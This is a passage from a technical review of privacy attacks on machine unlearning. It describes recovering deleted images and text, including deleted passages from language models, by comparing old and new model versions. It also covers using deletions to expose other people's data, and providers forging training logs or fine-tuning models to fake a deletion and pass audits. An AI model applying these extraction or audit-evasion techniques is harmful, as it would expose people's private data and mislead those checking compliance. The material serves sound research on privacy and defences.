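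Hu and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the training images, fine-tuned it for one pass on images from the remaining 20%, and then deleted a single image. The attack often recovered a recognisable picture from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10 when the provider unlearned the image with one gradient step, but it generally failed when the provider repeated the fine-tuning without the image.

The likely reason is the randomness in training. Two runs of a neural network differ in many ways unrelated to the deleted image, whereas linear regression has one best solution and reaches it every time. Exact retraining therefore hides the deleted record better in a neural network than in a simple model.

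This protection weakens when there is very little data. With a fine-tuning set of only eight images, Hu and colleagues recovered some recognisable objects even after exact retraining. The average LPIPS distance between the recovered and original images was 0.339 after exact retraining and 0.319 after the gradient step (lower means more similar).

Deleting many images at once makes reconstruction harder. For an update that deleted 128 images, Hu and colleagues show only five selected examples with recognisable content.

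Many approximate methods also train on retained data during the update, so the parameter change combines gradients from the deleted and retained data. *DRAUN (2025)* proves, under certain assumptions, that plain gradient inversion cannot reconstruct the deleted data perfectly in this case. It studies federated learning, in which users train on their own devices and send updates to a central server. In the same setting, *DRAGD (2025)* first creates data that imitate the retained data, then fits the deleted data to the rest of the parameter change.

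In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) separate the two gradients with a filter. They use 100 training images to find the directions in which ordinary data still produce gradients in the new model, and remove those directions from the parameter change. They then keep only the directions that were active in the old model. This leaves mostly the deleted image's gradient. The ImageNet reconstructions were still rough, and the attacker knew the correct label.

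The risk is much higher for data that the model has memorised. With SalUn, an unlearning method that changes only the most relevant parameters, Maheri and colleagues' membership attack had an AUC of 0.572 over all the deleted images, but 0.910 for the 1% that the model had memorised most strongly. Judging the risk by the overall AUC would therefore greatly underestimate how much protection an unusual photograph or medical record needs.

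### Finding out which class was deleted

A customer without access to the parameters can still learn what kind of data the provider deleted. Hu and colleagues began with random noise and altered it until the old model assigned it to a chosen class with more than 99.9% confidence. They made ten such images for each class and tested them again on the updated model. They then guessed that the deleted data came from the class with the largest drop in confidence.

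The model was trained on about 50 images from each of the ten STL-10 classes. Hu and colleagues repeated the test for each class, so random guessing would be right about once in ten tries.

| Share of the class deleted | Correct after approximate unlearning | Correct after exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The attack works best when the provider removes a large part of a class, which one person's request rarely does. The attack could matter for a face-recognition model, where each class is a person.

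*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that do not need the old model, but they work only if the provider has deleted an entire class. An attacker with query access generates a typical image for each class and looks for the class whose image produces unusual probabilities. An attacker who also has the parameters can generate the images more directly. With a small sample of the training data, they can also train new final layers on different classes and compare these with the provider's. The paper tests these attacks against five unlearning methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and reports that they can identify the deleted class effectively. The attacks do not reveal any single person's record.

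### Extracting deleted text from language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that exact unlearning can make it easier to extract deleted text from a language model. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and wants the rest. At each step, the attacker compares how likely each possible next word is under the old model, $p$, and the new one, $p'$, and calculates

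$$\log q = \log p' + w(\log p - \log p').$$

With $w = 2$, the score $q$ is proportional to $p^2/p'$. Suppose a deleted medical note continues with "lupus". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.4 and "lupus" 0.3, so it would choose "asthma". After the deletion, the model gives "asthma" 0.45 and "lupus" 0.02. The scores are about 0.36 for "asthma" and 4.5 for "lupus", so the attacker chooses "lupus". A filter excludes words to which the old model gave extremely low probabilities, because these words can otherwise get high scores.

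Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on three datasets covering news, biology and invented authors. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same pre-trained models, leaving out 10% of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each sentence in the news and biology data, or the question about an invented author, and had to recover the rest of the sentence or the answer. The table shows the share of deleted passages that each approach recovered in full.

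| Data | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

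The deletion worked well against people who had only the new model. But someone who had also kept the old one could recover 1.1 to 2.8 times as many passages as they could have without the deletion. The increase was smaller when the old model had memorised more, because that model already revealed much of the text by itself.

Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on 1,000 synthetic medical records, assuming the attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker recovered 14% of the deleted records in full using the old model alone, and 21% by comparing it with the new one.

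### Who can have both versions

Published weights are the clearest case of attackers having access to both versions of a model, because anyone can download and keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. If the developer later publishes a version without certain data, everyone who kept the first has both sets of parameters needed for the attacks on parameters. Developers of open models therefore have to weigh protecting new users against helping people with an old copy find out what changed.

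A hosting company is in a similar position because each new version passes through its servers. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* argues that access to both versions is often unrealistic because providers usually overwrite the old model. Overwriting prevents later queries to the old model, but it doesn't remove copies or answers that someone has already saved.

To test whether a record has been deleted, customers who can only query the model need the old model's answer for that record, so they must query it before the update. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a workaround in which the attacker trains a copy on the old model's answers and queries the copy later. A copy that imitates the model only roughly may miss the small differences these attacks depend on.

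Wu and colleagues suggest that someone who once tried to extract text from a language model could reuse the probabilities saved from that attempt. This is harder than using the old weights, because once the comparison selects a different word from the one the old model produced, the attacker needs the old model's probabilities for a new sentence, which they probably never saved. The service must also have returned detailed probabilities.

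Real updates also involve more changes than the experimental ones do. A company may add new data, fix errors and process hundreds of deletions before releasing a new version. This would probably make it much harder to reconstruct a single image, but it may not protect memorised text as well. When Wu and colleagues added unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times the amount deleted, the extraction rate fell only slightly.

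### Giving users less detail

A provider can make query-based attacks harder by returning less information. Chen and colleagues tested this on logistic regression with the Insta-NY data, where their attack had an AUC of 0.976. Returning only the highest probability gave little protection, reducing the AUC to 0.947. Returning only the predicted label reduced it to 0.546, because deleting one record rarely changes the label.

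The model's accuracy stays the same, but users lose the confidence scores. A doctor, for example, may need to know whether the model is 51% or 99% sure. Hiding the scores may also protect less than this test suggests. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a later attack that needs only labels. The attacker repeatedly queries both versions of the model with added noise and compares how the labels change.

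As a compromise, the provider can use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. It reduced the attack's AUC to between 0.610 and 0.654, depending on the attack classifier. Temperature scaling works only for models that calculate probabilities from raw scores in this way, which excludes decision trees.

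None of these measures helps against someone who has the parameters.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can protect a model's parameters as well as its answers. If the provider trains both versions from scratch with fresh noise, only the old model depends on the deleted record, so the old model's guarantee covers the pair. The record can then change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus an additive $\delta$. If the provider uses a quick update instead of retraining, the update also depends on the deleted record and needs its own protection.

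On the same logistic regression task, the score of Chen and colleagues' attack fell from 0.976 to 0.519, almost chance, with $\varepsilon = 4.64$. The formal guarantee at that setting is weak because $e^{4.64}$ is about 100, so it would allow a much stronger attack than the one they tested. With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2 and the guarantee is meaningful.

The guarantee also weakens with each version trained on the same record. If the provider releases ten models before someone asks for deletion, the simplest bound on that person's privacy loss is $10\varepsilon$. A provider that frequently updates its model needs to add more noise to each version to give the same protection.

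Chen and colleagues warn that the noise reduces accuracy but do not say by how much in their tests. Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off for a language model by adding noise during retraining. When they added enough noise that comparing the two models revealed little more than the old model did alone, the new model was barely better on the retained data than it had been before fine-tuning. They report the amount of noise but no value of $\varepsilon$.

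Adding noise only when a deletion request arrives is too late, because the old model has already exposed information about its training data. Differential privacy has to be in place before the first release, when the provider doesn't yet know who will ask for deletion.

### Changing the model again after unlearning

A less demanding option is to alter the new model before releasing it, so that the parameter change no longer points clearly to the deleted data. Hu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10. They judged a reconstruction too blurred to be useful when its LPIPS distance reached about 0.5. The table gives each model's accuracy as a share of the accuracy without the defence.

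| Defence | LPIPS distance | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, scale 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Removing 80% of the parameters | 0.48 | 83% |
| Removing 90% of the parameters | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

At the two lower learning rates in Hu and colleagues' table, fine-tuning on 100 additional images blurred the reconstructions and improved accuracy. These results do not support their conclusion that all three defences, including fine-tuning, greatly reduce the model's usefulness. A provider could easily fine-tune the model this way after every deletion.

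Fine-tuning might not work as a defense against a more careful attacker. The filter that Maheri and colleagues developed removes the effect of ordinary training data from the parameter change, so it might also remove much of the effect of fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tested the filter against fine-tuning.

Maheri and colleagues propose a different defence, also called WARP, which changes the parameters without changing the model's answers. In many networks, for example, the provider can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out. Such changes make the new parameters look very different from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the deleted data. In the ImageNet reconstruction test, the defence increased the LPIPS distance from 0.56 to 0.68.

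Changes to the model that leave every answer the same cannot stop an attacker who sees only the answers. Against membership inference, Maheri and colleagues therefore used another version of the defence, which preserves the model's behaviour on the retained data but lets it change on the deleted data. The table shows results for six approximate unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, with and without the defence.

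| Unlearning method | AUC with parameters | AUC with answers only, most memorised 1% | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.642 → 0.614 | 0.649 → 0.598 | 80.8% → 79.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.700 → 0.657 | 0.710 → 0.610 | 81.5% → 81.3% |
| PGU | 0.659 → 0.533 | 0.910 → 0.875 | 80.4% → 80.8% |
| SalUn | 0.721 → 0.705 | 0.910 → 0.826 | 80.2% → 80.3% |
| BadTeacher | 0.938 → 0.907 | 0.902 → 0.865 | 81.6% → 81.8% |
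| SRF-ON | 0.670 → 0.629 | 0.518 → 0.501 | 81.4% → 81.1% |

The defence lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but in most cases it removes only part of the leak. According to the abstract, it reduces the attacker's advantage by up to 92% when the attacker has the parameters. The paper's figure of 64% for attacks that use only the model's answers comes from measuring advantage as the distance from chance. By the same measure, the largest reduction in the table for an attacker with the parameters is 79%, for PGU. For BadTeacher the reduction is only 7%, and an attacker with both versions of the model could still identify most of the deleted images.

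## Deleting one's own data to expose other people's

In their survey, Liu and colleagues define the goal of a privacy attack on unlearning as learning about data that someone has asked to delete. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deletion can also expose people who never asked for one.

A simple example uses the median, the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose a dataset holds ten 0s, twelve 1s, and one person's secret value $w$, which is either 1/4 or 3/4. The median is the twelfth of these 23 values, which is 1. An attacker who owns one of the 1s then asks the provider to delete it. The remaining 22 values have two in the middle, and the provider publishes the lower one. This is the eleventh value, $w$, so the attacker learns the other person's secret.

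The provider did nothing wrong by the usual standard. It recomputed the result from the retain set, which Cohen and colleagues call perfect retraining.

They acknowledge the obvious objection that an exact median always reveals somebody's value, so the leak may be due more to the function than to the deletion. K-means, a common clustering method, leaks in a less obvious way. It divides data into $k$ groups and publishes the mean of each. With two groups of numbers on a line, an attacker deletes a point of their own on the far right. The right-hand mean moves left, and so does the boundary halfway between the two means, which can push a point from the left group into the right one. If the left group had four points with a mean of 2 and now has three with a mean of 1, the point that switched is $4 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 = 5$.

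The attacker does not know the group sizes at first, but can often work them out because each group must contain a whole number of points. In simulations with uniform data and with a mixture of two normal distributions, Cohen and colleagues isolated other people's points several times during an attack. They do not give a success rate.

### Reconstructing almost the whole dataset

The main theorem answers the objection about the median. It concerns a task that a provider can carry out once with differential privacy, so that a single answer reveals little about anyone. If the provider has to give a new, accurate answer after each deletion, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of records the attacker controls has to grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

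The proof builds on an attack that needs far more records. Each record is a number from 1 to $n$. A secret set $D$ contains half of these numbers, chosen at random, and the attacker owns another $3n$ copies of every number. The provider publishes an estimate of CountMod, which is how many of the numbers from 1 to $n$ have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes CountMod by at most 1, so a little noise makes a single estimate private.

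The attacker picks a group of numbers and finds out how many of them are in $D$:

1. The attacker deletes two copies of each number in the group, which leaves $3n-2$ of their own copies.
2. The provider publishes a new answer. A number in the group that is also in $D$ now appears $3n-1$ times, which leaves a remainder of 2, so it counts. A number in the group that is not in $D$ leaves a remainder of 1, and numbers outside the group leave 0 or 1, so none of these count. The answer is therefore roughly how many members of the group are in $D$.
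3. The attacker deletes a third copy of each number in the group. This restores the original remainders, and the attacker can ask about another group.

Noise hides the answer for a group with one member, since the true value is 0 or 1. But the attacker can ask about $n$ overlapping groups and combine the answers. Dwork and Yekhanin proved in 2008 that this recovers almost all of $D$ unless the errors are on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. For a million numbers, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, while a single private answer needs an error of only about $1/\varepsilon$.

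This attacker owns $3n^2$ records, far more than everyone else combined. Cohen and colleagues reduce the number by changing the task. Dwork and Yekhanin's groups are the same for every dataset, so the task itself can specify them. The attacker's records become identical "stars", and the number of stars in the dataset determines which group the provider must report on. Deleting $3k$ stars moves the provider to the next group. Because of this gap, the provider can miscount the stars by up to $k$, so it can add noise to that count too. The attacker needs $3kn$ stars for this version of the task.

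In the final version, the provider reports on $t$ groups at once, which reduces the number of stars to $3kn/t$. As long as $t$ grows more slowly than $n$, the provider can add enough noise to keep one release private without making its answers too inaccurate. The attacker deletes the stars in stages, collects all $n$ answers and reconstructs $D$.

The theorem covers any algorithm that keeps its answers accurate after each deletion, whether or not it retrains, so a better unlearning algorithm cannot prevent the leak. To prevent it, the provider would have to give less accurate answers or stop updating them.

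Cohen and colleagues designed the task for the proof, and no provider has an obvious reason to offer it. They did not attack a deployed model or a neural network. Their theorem applies as datasets grow without limit, so it does not give the number of records an attacker would need for a dataset of a given size. The smallest numbers apply only with an unusually weak choice of the privacy parameter $\delta$.

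### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a new requirement, undeleted-safety. An attacker who watches a series of deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what they could work out from the first output and the deleted values. Formally, an algorithm $A$ is $k$-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator $\text{Sim}$ such that, for every dataset $D$ and every sequence of up to $k$ deleted records $y_1, y_2, \ldots$,

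$$\text{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \ldots, y_j) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \ldots,\, A(D, y_1, \ldots, y_j)\big), \qquad j \le k.$$

The right-hand side is everything the provider publishes. The simulator has no access to the remaining data, so if it can imitate the whole series of outputs, the later ones reveal nothing new about those data. In stronger versions of the definition, the attacker can choose each deletion after seeing the previous output, or decide during the attack whose records to take over.

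An exact sum satisfies the definition. If the first total is 100 and the deleted value is 7, anyone can work out that the next total is 93. A public bulletin board also satisfies it, because the board after a deletion is the old board without the deleted message. The median fails because the old median, 1, and the deleted value, also 1, are not enough to determine whether the simulator should output 1/4 or 3/4.

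Allowing sums and bulletin boards is a deliberate change from several earlier definitions. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) requires that observers cannot tell which of two records a person deleted. An exact sum breaks this rule because the change in the total equals the deleted value.

A provider can also combine undeleted-safety with differential privacy for the remaining people. For a sum, it adds noise once, publishes the result, and then subtracts each deleted value exactly. The error stays the same however many people leave. If the provider also had to protect the people who leave, the error would have to grow at least logarithmically with the number of deletions. The same approach works for any result that can be calculated from a modest number of sums, including some of the models in Cao and Yang's original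 work on unlearning. For an approximate median, the provider can publish noisy counts of the values in each range and subtract deleted values from those counts.

The definition does not limit what the first release reveals. A provider that publishes its whole dataset at the outset satisfies it, because later deletions can reveal nothing more. The definition also does not protect the deleted records. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person should be free to delete her data even if doing so exposes it, but this assumes that someone has told her about the risk.

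Undeleted-safety does not require deletion. Cohen and colleagues point out that a provider could publish the exact median once, ignore every deletion request and still be undeleted-safe. A provider therefore needs a separate standard to judge whether it has removed the data.

### Requests that respond to earlier models

The attackers in these examples can plan their deletions in advance. In practice, people often decide to delete their data because of something a published model has revealed, and such requests can break guarantees that hold for requests fixed beforehand.

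*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical example of an attack on SISA, the sharded retraining method. Every training example appears twice, and the provider distributes the data at random over three shards. Each shard's model can correctly label only the examples in its shard. The majority vote is therefore right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If an attacker requests deletion of every example that the system labels correctly, only the pairs that share a shard remain, and the system labels all of them incorrectly. Retraining from scratch would reshuffle the remaining data, and the new system would label about two-thirds of it correctly.

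SISA counts as exact unlearning only if deletion requests do not depend on the published models. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this problem in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, assuming the provider publishes every shard's model. They guessed which shard held each image by checking which model was most confident about it, then deleted the images from half of the shards. The resulting models differed measurably from retrained ones.

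One defense is to use differential privacy to hide the provider's random choices, such as which records go to which shard. The theorem behind this defense requires so much noise that it gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings, but much less noise stopped this particular attack, with a modest loss of accuracy. Methods that use no randomness, or that make new random choices after each request, are not vulnerable in this way.

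Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, found that even retraining from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues still treated as the ideal, can reveal deleted data. In their example, a dataset is either $\{-2, -1, 2\}$ or $\{-2, 1, 2\}$, and a service publishes the sum, which is $-1$ or $1$. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and if it is positive, everyone with a positive number does. The service recomputes the sum from the remaining data and gets $2$ in the first case and $-2$ in the second. Someone who sees only this new sum, and knows how people tend to react, can tell whether the deleted data included $-1$ or $1$.

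Something similar could happen with a real model. Suppose an attack on a published model identifies one member of a minority group, and many other members then delete their data. The next model performs noticeably worse for that group. Even if the provider removed the first person's record perfectly, the others' deletions still reveal which group he belonged to.

Chourasia and Shah prove that when requests can depend on earlier outputs, a provider cannot protect deleted records without also protecting the records that remain. Otherwise, a model can reveal something about a person who is still in the data, other people can base their requests on it, and those requests will leave a trace in the model after that person's record is deleted. Their method adds noise during training to protect the remaining people, then runs more noisy training steps after each deletion to erase what the model learned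 from the deleted records.

Cohen and colleagues object that this definition is too strict for sums and bulletin boards, and that it examines each release separately. Suppose a service first publishes the random bits 0110. After a deletion, it secretly picks a remaining record, 1010, flips the published bits wherever that record has a 1, and publishes the result, 1100. Each release looks random on its own, but anyone who compares the two can see which bits changed and recover the record. Cohen and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, but it shows why a guarantee for people whose data remains has to cover all the releases together.

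People whose data remains may also be unable to react in time. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* contrasts Alice, who can respond to the effects of other people's deletions, with Bob, whose personal information appears in the final model's output after everyone's requests have gone through.

### The privacy onion effect

The best evidence that deletion can expose other people in real models comes from *The Privacy Onion Effect*, by Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022). They ranked the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by how easily membership inference could identify them. They then removed the 5,000 most vulnerable, most of them unusual or mislabelled, and trained new models on the rest, which had seemed fairly safe.

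With a threshold that wrongly flagged only one non-member in 10,000, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were later kept. Removing the most exposed images and retraining the model raised the share it identified among those 45,000 to 0.6%.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Repeated measurements gave almost identical rankings, so the effect was not due to chance. Removing 5,000 random images or the 5,000 safest did not have the same effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The effect also remained after they removed duplicate images. They suggest that an unusual image is harder to single out when the training data also contain similar images that are even more unusual.

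A few deletions can expose a particular image. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. The table shows results from Carlini and colleagues, who removed 25 chosen images for each target. An advantage of 0 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right.

| Target images (average of ten) | Advantage before removal | Advantage after removal |
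|---|---|---|
| Images most affected by the onion effect | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Random images | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Images that were initially very safe | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this method to choose deletion requests that expose a particular person, but they did not simulate such an attacker. The attacker would need the right to delete those 25 images. To find them, the researchers trained 200,000 models using the whole dataset and about 1,000 hours of GPU time, neither of which an ordinary user has. Accidental exposure may be the more realistic danger. If the most exposed people learn of their risk from an audit and all delete their data, the people rated safe in that audit may no longer be safe.

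Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found signs of a broader effect. They retrained image classifiers from scratch without the deleted data and ran an existing membership attack before and after. Across four datasets, the attack correctly identified 72–82% of retained images as members before deletion and 83–91% after. These figures do not include how often the attack wrongly labelled unseen images as members, so some of the increase could come from the attack labelling more images as members overall.

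Fu and colleagues also built an attack that compares the outputs of the old and new models to classify each record as deleted, retained or never used. It was right 95.6% of the time against a SISA system trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker does not influence the deletions and only needs to query both models. The attack was weaker when the system returned labels without probabilities, was trained with differential privacy, or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

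### Perfect retraining as a security standard

The case for retraining as the right standard for deletion is still strong. The retrained model does not depend on the deleted person's data, and it gives researchers a clear target for testing faster methods. On its own, it reveals no more than the model the provider would have published if that person had never taken part. In the median example, the provider would have published $w$ from the start if the attacker had not contributed a 1. In the onion experiment, the newly exposed images would have been just as exposed if the unusual ones had never been in the dataset.

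This defence does not work against the attack in the reconstruction theorem, where each answer is private by itself and only the series reveals the data. Retraining determines what each new output should be, but does not limit what the outputs reveal together. The attacker could also get the same answers without deletion, by adding stars a few at a time, provided that the service updates its answers as new data arrive. The leak occurs because the provider keeps publishing accurate results about the same people while an attacker controls how the rest of the data change.

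Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the February 2026 paper. The most direct follow-up, *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, September 2026), shares three of the earlier paper's four authors. It keeps retraining as a consistency rule. If two different histories of additions and deletions leave the same data, all later answers must have the same distribution. It separately requires differential privacy across the entire series of releases. This protects the people who leave as well as those who stay, but it excludes exact sums and bulletin boards, which undeleted-safety allows.

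Kaplan and colleagues show that noisy sums, histograms and some clustering methods can satisfy both rules with about the same error as privacy alone requires. For sums, this works because the noise does not depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about what people have deleted.

Counting how many different values a dataset contains is harder. Existing private algorithms can add less noise when values rarely appear or disappear, but this requires tracking past changes, including those involving deleted records, which the consistency rule forbids. If an algorithm follows both the privacy and consistency rules, its error must grow at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of updates, even if nobody deletes anything. With privacy alone, the error in such cases grows much more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues do not know whether the consistency rule also reduces accuracy in the worst case.

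A provider can already follow both rules by retraining a neural network with fresh differentially private noise. But each retrained model it releases adds to the privacy loss of everyone whose data remains. An attacker with many records could speed up that loss by requesting their deletion one at a time, unless the provider processes requests in batches.

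## Providers that claim a deletion they did not make

In the attacks described so far, the provider carries out its users' deletion requests. But providers have reasons not to, because retraining takes computing time and losing data can make the model less accurate. A user who asks for deletion normally gets no evidence that it happened, and she can't compare the provider's model with one retrained without her data because she doesn't have such a model.

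Researchers have developed two main ways to check whether a provider has deleted data as it claims. In one, users mark their data and test whether the marks still affect the model. In the other, an auditor replays the provider's record of the retraining. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods a dishonest provider could use to evade these checks. The first passes both checks but gains the provider little. The second passes the replay check and preserves almost all of what the model learned from the deleted data, but users who marked their data can detect it.

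### Testing for a private trigger

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses backdoors to let users test for deletion themselves. Each participating user secretly picks a small pattern, such as a few pixels in fixed positions, and a random class. She adds the pattern to some of her images and changes their labels to that class before handing them over. After requesting deletion, she sends the model new images with the pattern and counts how often it returns her chosen class.

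Suppose this happens 90% of the time if the provider kept her data and 10% of the time if it deleted them. She sends ten queries and accuses the provider if the trigger works at least six times. The chance of accusing an honest provider is

$$\alpha = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015,$$

and the chance of missing a dishonest one is

$$\beta = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.0016.$$

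If she lowers the threshold to five, the two error rates swap. Ten queries therefore can't bring both below one in a thousand. With 30 queries and a threshold of 15, both are below one in ten million.

More queries also help if the provider weakens the trigger. If the provider cuts its success rate from 90% to 50%, the ten-query test with a threshold of six misses 62% of dishonest providers. With 30 queries and a threshold of ten, the test misses about 2% and still wrongly flags fewer than one honest provider in a thousand.

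Sommer and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one text dataset, with four types of neural network. When 5% of users took part and marked half their data, 30 queries were enough to bring both error rates below one in a thousand. The marks had little effect on the model's ordinary accuracy. Backdoor defences made the triggers less reliable but did not defeat the test. A provider may also use such defences for legitimate reasons.

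The user can estimate the 10% figure by trying her pattern on the model before she uploads her data, or by testing a second pattern that she never used. She needs enough images to plant a working trigger, and she has to query the model anonymously so that the provider can't give her special answers. The main limitation is that she has to mark her data in advance, so someone who discovers that a company copied her photographs from the web years ago has no trigger to test.

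### Passing the test with a little fine-tuning

A provider can infer from a deletion request which records the user is likely to test. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a provider can exploit this. The provider briefly fine-tunes the model on the marked images with their true labels. The trigger stops working, but the provider has trained the model further on the images that the user wanted removed.

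A similar trick works against membership inference. The provider fine-tunes the model until its outputs on the records it was asked to delete resemble its outputs on records that were never in the training data. Xu and colleagues argue that both tricks take less computation than a real deletion.

An alternative, IndirectVerify, uses different data for the deletion request and the test. As in *Hidden Poison*, the user plants altered images that make the model misclassify one other image. She then asks the provider to delete the altered images and checks whether the model now classifies the other image correctly. The provider sees which images she wants deleted but not which image she will test.

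Preparing the images requires the same knowledge of the provider's network as that attack. Few ordinary users could do this alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could prepare the images for the user.

### Replaying the training record

In a reproduction-based test, the provider keeps a record of its retraining, and an auditor repeats the steps. For each step $t$, the record contains the model's parameters $\theta_t$, the batch of data $B_t$ and the update rule. With ordinary gradient descent, the record is valid if every step satisfies

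$$\big\|\theta_t - \big(\theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1}; B_t)\big)\big\| \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad B_t \cap D_f = \emptyset.$$

The first condition requires each set of parameters to follow from the previous one. The tolerance $\tau$ allows for small rounding differences between computers. The second condition requires that no batch contain anything from the forget set.

This test doesn't depend on marks, so it can cover any record. But a full replay takes as much computation as the retraining, and the auditor needs access to the remaining users' data.

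### Why parameters alone cannot prove a deletion

A provider can fake a deletion by altering its training log, because each training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch contains two records, with gradients of 1 and 3. A batch of two other records, each with a gradient of 2, produces the same update. If a user asks the provider to delete the record with gradient 3, the provider can replace the first batch with the second in the log and leave the model unchanged. The altered log then shows a valid training run that never used the user's record.

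Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. To find a replacement batch, they drew many at random and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. For standard models and datasets, the replacements reproduced the original updates within a small error.

The same parameters can arise from training with or without a given record, so inspecting them can't show whether the provider deleted that record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can be held only to the claim that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm in a way that outsiders can audit. They also reject definitions of approximate unlearning based on how close the new parameters are to those of a retrained model.

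This argument is convincing for any single model, but it does not refute exact unlearning or certified removal, whose definitions depend on the whole procedure. In an honest retraining, the choice of batches does not depend on the deleted record. A forger examines that record to find a suitable replacement, so information about it can survive. The finished training log looks the same in both cases, which makes them hard for an auditor to distinguish.

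### Two ways to fake a retraining

Leaving the model unchanged is risky because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an auditor who receives identical parameters after several deletion requests would notice. Their two attacks avoid this problem.

In the retraining attack, the provider trains a new model but chooses the batches to imitate training on the full dataset. It first draws each batch from all the data, including the forget set. If the batch contains deleted examples, the provider either replaces each one with the most similar retained example from the same class, or draws 50 random batches from the retain set and uses the one whose gradient is closest to the original batch's. It then trains on the substitute batch, so its record of the training is accurate and passes the replay test even with $\tau = 0$.

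The same substitution defeats the trigger test. If a user adds her pattern to a picture of an aeroplane and labels it "cat", the provider replaces the picture with one of a real cat, and the model never learns the trigger. The attack would probably also pass IndirectVerify, since the substitutes lack the changes that caused the error, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

In the forging attack, the provider edits the record of the original training. It keeps each batch that contains no deleted data and shifts the saved parameters slightly. For a batch that contains deleted data, it substitutes similar examples and recomputes that one step from the original parameters. Consecutive steps no longer match exactly, so the forged record can pass verification only if the verifier allows some mismatch.

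The provider can recompute the steps in parallel because they don't depend on one another. With $P$ parallel processes and batches of $m$ records, the attack takes

$$\frac{p}{P} + \frac{1-p}{mP}, \qquad p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)^m$$

of the time needed for honest retraining, where $p$ is the share of batches that contain deleted data. For a dataset of 50,000 records and batches of 128, deleting one record affects about 0.26% of the batches. Forging then takes about 1% of the retraining time, even without parallel processing. If the request covers 10% of the data, it affects almost every batch, and the only saving comes from running the steps in parallel.

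### Results against the two tests

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with three types of neural network. For the trigger test, they added a four-pixel pattern to 10% of the forget set. The table shows how often the trigger worked afterwards.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | 99.8% | 93.3% | 98.2% |
| Honest retraining | 10.2% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
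| Retraining attack | 10.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Forging attack | 99.5% | 91.4% | 98.1% |

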